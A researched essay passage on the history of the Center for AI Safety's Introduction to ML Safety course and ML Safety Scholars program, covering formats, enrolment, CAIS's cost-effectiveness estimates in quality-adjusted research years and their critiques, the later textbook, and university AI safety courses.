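| Spring 2023 | 20 February–21 April 2023 | at least 5 | $500 |
| Summer 2023 | 12 June–14 August 2023 | 5–10 | $500 |

Woodside's data gave little reason to turn beginners away. Neither having taken an online machine learning course nor having studied advanced mathematics predicted who would drop out of MLSS, or what grades the graduates got. The grade comparison is weak because it covers only students who passed, but the dropout comparison also includes those who didn't finish. A better reason for the new requirement is that MLSS had spent more than half of its teaching time on prerequisites, which students could learn elsewhere. For the summer 2023 run, the Center for AI Safety told people without the background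 to work through parts of the same MIT and Michigan courses first.

The new format ran for eight weeks at five hours a week, or 40 hours in total. Even the shortened safety unit of MLSS, at 30 hours a week for two weeks, probably took more of a student's time. A week in the fall consisted of about an hour of recorded lectures, one or two hours of reading, one or two hours of written work, and an hour of discussion. This time the Center for AI Safety paid facilitators about $30 an hour to lead the groups. It offered an introductory track for people new to AI safety and an advanced one for those who knew the arguments about x-risk and wanted to learn about the research. Participants didn't have to be students, but the stipend was only for people who could legally work in the United States, whereas about half of the MLSS graduates had lived elsewhere.

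Woodside had agreed in May that MLSS should have opened applications earlier, but the fall call again left little time to apply, with eight days for participants and five for facilitators.

By spring, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Skill up in ML for AI safety*, participants also had optional weekly office hours. In a comment there, someone who had helped design the course recommended MLAB, a bootcamp in machine learning engineering, for learning to build things in PyTorch, a standard programming library, and this course for learning to read papers and finding out what researchers were working on. That fits the summer 2023 run, in which reading took two or three hours a week, more than any other activity.

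The Center for AI Safety (2023) reported in its review of the year that about 100 students, researchers and industry engineers joined the two online cohorts of 2023. It didn't report how many of them finished, how many were researchers, or how many people took part in the fall of 2022. The completion rate matters because the earlier program lost 40% of its students. More participants may have finished the later runs, since the work was much lighter and they were better prepared, but they also had far less money to lose by leaving. All three runs were online by default. Each time, CAIS said there might be in-person sections at universities, but it named no university that held one.

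The summer 2023 run is the last with published dates, but CAIS has never announced an end to the program. CAIS was still inviting people on its website to express interest in the "next semester" on 20 March 2026, when Longterm Wiki's *Intro to ML Safety Course* saved a copy. In December 2025, the Center for AI Safety's *CAIS Field Building* listed the facilitated program, with discussion groups and a small stipend, among its resources for students but not among its active projects. People who fill in the form in 2026 are probably better off starting the lectures without waiting for a reply.

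### Studying alone

They can start at once because the recordings, slides, notes and assignments are all still free online. In 2023 freeCodeCamp, a nonprofit that teaches programming, released the lectures as a single YouTube video of about nine hours. Class Central's *AI Safety* lists the video's 22 chapters, which follow the order of the course, starting with the introduction and the deep learning review.

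It is easy to skip the work when learning from videos. One engineer watched the lectures and browsed the review questions, which was enough to write a long and useful critique, *My Thoughts on the ML Safety Course*. Someone who wants to do research would get more from the coding assignments, but nobody grades them outside a facilitated run. MLSS graduates valued the pressure that a facilitated run provides. One commented that it is hard to stay motivated alone when there is so much material about AI and so little reward for learning it.

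The course still appears in lists for independent learners. In May 2026, *self study*, a catalogue of AI safety courses, listed it as a "PhD-level survey course". That description could discourage people unnecessarily, since many of the first graduates were 18 or 19 years old, though they had five weeks of preparation and someone to answer their questions.

### A textbook for everyone else

By 2024, CAIS was focusing its teaching on a different audience. *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (Hendrycks, 2024) requires no technical knowledge. Hendrycks argues that making AI safe is more than a machine learning problem, and draws on engineering, economics and other fields to explain the problem. CAIS put the book online in spring 2024, and Taylor & Francis published it in December.

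Much of the ML course is still recognizable in the book. A chapter on single AI systems has sections on monitoring, robustness, alignment and systemic safety, followed by one on safety and general capabilities. Another chapter covers safety engineering, including risk decomposition, accident models and black swans. Machine ethics, which was one lecture in the course, now has its own chapter, and the lectures on cooperative AI and natural selection have become part of a chapter on collective action problems. But the four research areas that made up most of the syllabus now share one chapter out of eight. The book explains deep learning without mathematics, and its last chapter covers governance, which the course left out.

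The accompanying online course also works differently. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (2024) describes nine weeks in small discussion groups, then four weeks on a project of the participant's own, at about five hours a week. There are no set coding assignments, though participants can choose a technical project. In the summer of 2025, one prize went to work on adversarial attacks, while other winners wrote about whistleblowing and China's computing power.

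This format drew 240 participants in its first year, more than twice as many as the two ML cohorts of 2023 (Center for AI Safety, 2024). The center's review for 2024 mentions no new ML cohort. Other groups took up the course too. AISIG, a student group in the Dutch city of Groningen, announced in *Courses* that it would teach the textbook course in 2024–2025. It had previously taught AI Safety Fundamentals to more than 40 students and wanted a course with a broader scope.

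CAIS has also recruited far outside computer science. In *AI Safety Opportunity for Politics and IR Researchers and Professionals*, Edson (2025) invited political scientists to a cohort running from 3 November 2025 to 1 February 2026, the latest cohort with published dates. Edson had already sent the same mailing list a similar invitation for the summer. Participants get a certificate but, unlike the ML students, no stipend.

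The textbook is free to read online and is also available in print and as an audiobook. Since 2026, Coursera has also offered a shorter free course, "Introduction to AI Safety", which Hendrycks's site describes as an abridged and updated version of the book. It is probably the "new introductory course on AI safety" mentioned in the 13 October 2026 issue of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter*. Its three modules cover what AI can do and what drives progress, the major risks, and governance strategies; none is about technical safety research.

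## Whether the course brought machine learning researchers into safety work

Enrolment figures and test results can support the modest claim that the course taught safety research to people who already wanted to learn about it. A bolder claim is that the course changed what its students went on to research. Testing that would require comparing their later work with that of similar people who didn't take the course. MLSS turned away about 350 applicants who could have served as a comparison, although those CAIS admitted were presumably stronger. The boldest claim is that established machine learning researchers with little interest in safety took the course and then changed topics. Testing that would require identifying those researchers and comparing what they published before and after the course.

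There is fairly good evidence that the course taught students about safety. Woodside's *ML Safety Scholars Summer 2022 Retrospective* reported that exam results and reading responses suggested students had some grasp of the safety material. But nine in ten graduates had come across AI safety or effective altruism before they applied, so some would probably have gone into safety work anyway. In 2023, CAIS tried to estimate how much difference its programs made.

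### Counting research years

CAIS published its estimates for MLSS in July 2023, in *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research*. The estimates are in quality-adjusted research years (QARYs). One QARY is 2,000 hours of work, done now, by a research scientist of average ability at peak productivity, on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness.

CAIS converts other work into this unit. An hour of a professor's research counts as 10 hours of a scientist's, and an hour of an engineer's or PhD student's counts as 0.1. Topics get weights too. Trojans count as 10 times as relevant as adversarial robustness and power aversion as 100 times, while some machine learning topics count as zero. For one participant, the formula is:

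QARYs = scientist-equivalence × ability × total over the career of (research time × relevance × productivity × time discount × chance of still working in AI)

"Scientist-equivalence" is the weight for the type of researcher, averaged over the jobs the participant might end up in. CAIS calculates the result with and without the program and counts the difference as the benefit.

The post starts with an example that leaves out most of these factors. A program spends $200,000 on 10 undergraduates, each of whom has a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist. They graduate in 2 years and retire 60 years from now, which gives them 58 years of work. With the program they research adversarial robustness, and without it they research something with no relevance to safety. Each student therefore adds 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 QARYs, and all ten add 11.6. Dividing by $0.2 million gives 58 QARYs per $1 million.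 (It is a coincidence that this is also the number of years.)

### How MLSS scored

CAIS put the cost of MLSS at $330,000 and its benefit at 64 QARYs, or 1.16 per student, which implies about 55 students. It then replaced the simple assumptions in stages. The table shows the results in QARYs per $1 million, next to those for a scholarship for undergraduates doing safety research.

| After adjusting for | MLSS | Undergraduate stipends |
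|---|---|---|
| Cost and number of students | 190 | 560 |
| Chances of a research career | 270 | 2,600 |
| Ability and choice of topic | 1,000 | 18,000 |
| Productivity, leaving AI and time discount | 19 | 340 |

The estimate for MLSS rose at the second stage because CAIS accounted for the possibility that some students would become professors, whose work counts heavily in the estimate. It rose again at the third stage because some safety topics score far above adversarial robustness, even though CAIS rated the average MLSS student slightly below average in ability, at 0.9.

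The estimate then fell by a factor of about 50, largely because of the time discount. CAIS treats research done a year from now as worth 20% less than research done today. A student entering the third year of college might finish a PhD in roughly eight years, when research would be worth 0.8⁸ ≈ 0.17 as much, so about six years of research then would equal one year now. In the simple example, the discount alone would reduce 58 years of work to the equivalent of about 2.9.

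The modelers chose such a steep discount because new research topics tend to grow exponentially, which means a person who joins a field of 3 people can influence it far more than one who joins a field of 300. They thought a discount rate as high as 30% was plausible. But they acknowledged that others might expect the most useful safety work to need more advanced models, in which case later research could be worth more. If the value of research rose by 20% a year, a year of research today would be worth less than a quarter as much as a year of research eight years from now.

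The discount can't explain why MLSS did worse than the stipends, because both fell by about the same factor. According to CAIS, MLSS's small effect on the relevance of students' later research hurt it most. CAIS assumed that without the program, MLSS students would have chosen topics about as relevant as those of students in a university AI safety group, but it expected the group to change its members' choices more.

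The table suggests that other factors mattered at least as much in the comparison with stipends. The stipends had a threefold advantage on cost, and the adjustment for research careers more than tripled it. Ability and choice of topic together increased it by a further factor of just under two. A program for people who already have a research placement will naturally produce more researchers per dollar than one that spends five weeks teaching beginners machine learning.

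### Students or professionals

CAIS applied the same model to events for working researchers, which is where the course's original audience comes in.

| Program | Cost | QARYs | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship, for high school students | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |
| MLSS | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| Funding a PhD student to study Trojans for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |
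| Student group at a top university | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Funding a scientist to study Trojans for one year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| Undergraduate stipends | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| Trojan Detection Challenge, a prize competition | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| ML safety workshop at NeurIPS | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| ML safety social at NeurIPS | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |

In the estimate, the NeurIPS social is about 1,500 times as cost-effective as MLSS. Much of the gap comes from price, since the social cost about $15 per person and MLSS cost around $6,000 for each of its roughly 55 students. Attendees at a NeurIPS social also already do research, and some are professors.

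There is good reason to doubt these results. CAIS counted as an attendee anyone it thought had stayed for more than five minutes. A commenter who read the code calculated that the model had about 312 attendees on average, each gaining about half a QARY, and found this surprising for a social event. By the same arithmetic, an MLSS student gained about 0.12 QARYs from ten weeks of work. A short conversation with a professor may be worth four times as much as a summer of teaching an undergraduate, but CAIS assumed the change in attendees' research without measuring it.

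Still, the comparison points to a weakness in using MLSS to reach researchers. Most of the undergraduates were years away from doing any research, while even a slight change of direction is valuable in someone who already runs a laboratory.

CAIS acknowledged that most of the inputs were second-hand guesses made after "a short moment of thought" and then adjusted for consistency. The modelers said that two plausible views about which topics matter could produce results that differed by a factor of 1,000, and that the estimates should inform decisions but not settle them. In the analysis of professional events, they wrote that asking practitioners how a program had affected people's research topics was not a robust method. They recommended comparing participants' research records before and after a program with those of a control group.

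Readers had trouble working out where the numbers came from. In the comments on *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research*, one asked which inputs reflected CAIS's own views and which came from evidence such as feedback surveys, but got no answer in the thread. Another asked how a year of funding for one scientist could produce 84 research years. The reply was that CAIS had imagined someone 10 times as able as the average researcher, working on a topic 10 times as relevant as adversarial robustness, which gives 100 before small reductions for time and productivity. Someone then checked the published code for the tenfold ability and found that every ability setting was one.

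The first of those readers also asked whether CAIS had changed its programs because of the results. The post already says that MLSS was discontinued and replaced by Introduction to ML Safety, which CAIS expected to be more cost-effective. That seems likely, since the later runs paid much smaller stipends and took people who were closer to doing research. However, a shorter course might also change fewer minds, and CAIS gave no estimate for it. The model also doesn't explain what CAIS did next, because QARYs count only technical research and leave out the policy work that many people on its later textbook course might do.

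### What became of the students

Woodside wrote that the real test of MLSS would come when CAIS asked the students what they were doing and how the course had helped. CAIS planned to do this in the spring of 2023 but has published no such survey.

A survey that spring would have been too early for many of them anyway. Half of the graduates were in their first or second year of college in autumn 2022, so those on four-year degrees would have finished in 2025 or 2026. CAIS could learn much more by asking them now. An outsider could also look up their later papers, because CAIS published a list of the graduates and their final projects. Such a search would show how many went into safety research, but not how many did so because of MLSS.

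The available evidence is a set of comments from the end of the program, which Woodside picked because they stood out. One graduate wrote that MLSS "has definitely altered the course of my career". Another was planning a reading group on ML safety at their university, and a third was still fairly unsure about being a good fit for technical research. Some students came away less keen on safety research. Woodside didn't consider this a failure, since many had joined to find out whether the work suited them. Discouraging people who would have disliked the work helps them, though it would count as a loss under the QARY model if they might have become safety researchers.

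The teaching assistants' later careers would be even weaker evidence. Woodside hired them partly for their experience in machine learning safety, so most were probably already heading into the field.

A few people who took the course on their own have written about it. *Reflections on the Intro to ML Safety Course* (azrilhafizi, April 2024) describes at length what the course taught. Another student condensed the course into about 30 pages to help others decide whether to study the subject. The oil and gas engineer who wrote *My Thoughts on the ML Safety Course* found its engineering approach especially valuable but had never worked in machine learning. These people clearly learned a lot, which is good evidence that the free materials work for a determined reader, but not that the course changed anyone's research.

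### Established researchers

TW123 and colleagues hoped the course would become the default for machine learning researchers interested in safety. CAIS never reported how many established researchers took it. It mentioned "researchers" among the 2023 participants, but that could mean anyone from first-year PhD students to professors.

By then CAIS was also advertising the course to people already interested in AI safety. *Skill up in ML for AI safety with the Intro to ML Safety*, the notice for the spring 2023 run, recommends it to people with a machine learning background who want a research career in AI safety. That is a sensible way to fill a class, but the description doesn't fit researchers who have never thought about AI safety or who think it is silly.

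Others approached researchers directly instead of waiting for them to sign up. In February and March 2022, a few months before CAIS released the course, the person who ran the AI Safety Field Building Hub had interviewed 97 AI researchers with papers at major conferences, according to *Retrospective on the AI Safety Field Building Hub*. The interviews don't show that anyone changed topics either, but the interviewer at least knew that these were established researchers.

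### University courses

CAIS had also hoped that professors would teach the course. A team member said in the comments on the announcement that some universities would run a version that autumn, but did not name them. No known public syllabus shows a professor outside CAIS adopting the course.

Several universities have since built their own safety courses. Harvard's *CS 2881R* (2025) had much the same prerequisites as Introduction to ML Safety, including basic machine learning and the ability to train a neural network. Boaz Barak, who also works at OpenAI, planned 13 lectures, each with an experiment that a group of students would present. Some of the planned subjects overlapped with the CAIS course, such as adversarial robustness, interpretability and the balance between capabilities and safety. Others were mostly new, including model specifications, AI that speeds up AI research, and economic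 effects.

UC San Diego's *DSC 291 Safety in Generative AI* (2025) came closer to the old syllabus. Yu-Xiang Wang taught attacks on image classifiers, robust training and data poisoning, and students implemented an attack in class. A session on existential threats included student presentations and a discussion. But Wang used separate slides and spent much of the rest of the course on language models, privacy, and detecting or watermarking AI-generated content. Stanford's 2025 course also had its own lectures, with guests from OpenAI, Anthropic and other organizations.

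The CAIS course does not appear in any of these three schedules. The courses may share some readings with it, but their instructors seem to have designed them independently. In spring 2026, the University of Chicago also built the safety sessions of a course on language models around research papers, several of which came out after CAIS recorded its lectures.

The age of those lectures may be one reason professors didn't use them. Most of the robustness examples involve image classifiers, whereas students in 2025 wanted to know about jailbreaks and AI agents. An instructor who has to replace that much material may as well write new lectures. Professors who already do research in the area also have less need for somebody else's slides.

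Students learned some of the ideas anyway, from people who had helped develop them. Nicholas Carlini, who wrote "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" with Hendrycks, gave guest lectures on adversarial robustness and jailbreaks at both Harvard and Stanford. Hendrycks co-taught a course at Berkeley, "Understanding LLMs: Foundations and Safety". In *UC Berkeley course on LLMs and ML Safety*, a short notice about the lecture videos, he directed readers to the newer textbook's website but not to Introduction to ML Safety.
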